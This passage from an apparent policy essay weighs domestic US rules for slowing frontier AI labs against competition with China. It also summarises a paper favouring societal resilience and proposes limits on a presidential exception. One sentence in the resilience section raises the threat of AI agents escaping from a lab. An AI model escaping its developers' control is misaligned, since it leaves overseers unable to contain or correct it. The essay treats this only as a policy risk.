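The third objection is that China would catch up. Leicht thinks this objection is becoming less persuasive in Washington, because the American lead is large enough and the danger visible enough that Congress or the president may act without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a workable rule by then, he expects politicians to do something blunt, such as shutting down one or two labs. The sudden ban on Anthropic's models in June makes this plausible.

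In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they don't expect superintelligence to remake society. They think people and organizations will adopt AI more slowly than it improves, so capability alone won't determine how soon its effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They want institutional reform rather than the status quo, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

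If they are right, a threshold based on checkable tasks could take effect long before AI changed much outside the labs. Resilience also protects against models from any country. A hospital that can keep operating after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker used an American or a Chinese model. But slow adoption by hospitals and banks would do little to contain agents that escaped from a lab. Resilience is also compatible with a slowdown, which could provide the time needed to build it.

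### Does a domestic rule only move the race to states?

If a rule stopped every American lab at once, no lab would have to worry about losing ground to the others, but the government would have to consider the country's lead over China. If the law let the president suspend the rule whenever China seemed too close, the halt would depend on a private estimate of China's progress, which labs would have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Anthropic's policy has the same weakness at the level of a single company.

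But the problem would probably be smaller at that level, because the country's lead over China is longer than most labs' leads over one another. A government can also do things a company can't, such as restrict exports, negotiate a treaty and require labs to protect their models from theft, and it doesn't need an antitrust waiver to do them.

A domestic metric could also help in negotiations with China. If American inspectors already counted the computing power that labs spent on research, American negotiators could offer to let Chinese inspectors check the count and ask for the same in return. They would have much less to offer if the slowdown depended only on an official's private opinion.

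Until there is a treaty, a domestic rule needs an exception for when a foreign rival gets close. Congress could limit that exception as it limited the exceptions for failing banks. The president would have to give written reasons, get a second official's agreement and renew the decision every 90 days. The public might see only part of the evidence, since much of it would come from intelligence agencies, but a congressional committee could examine the rest.
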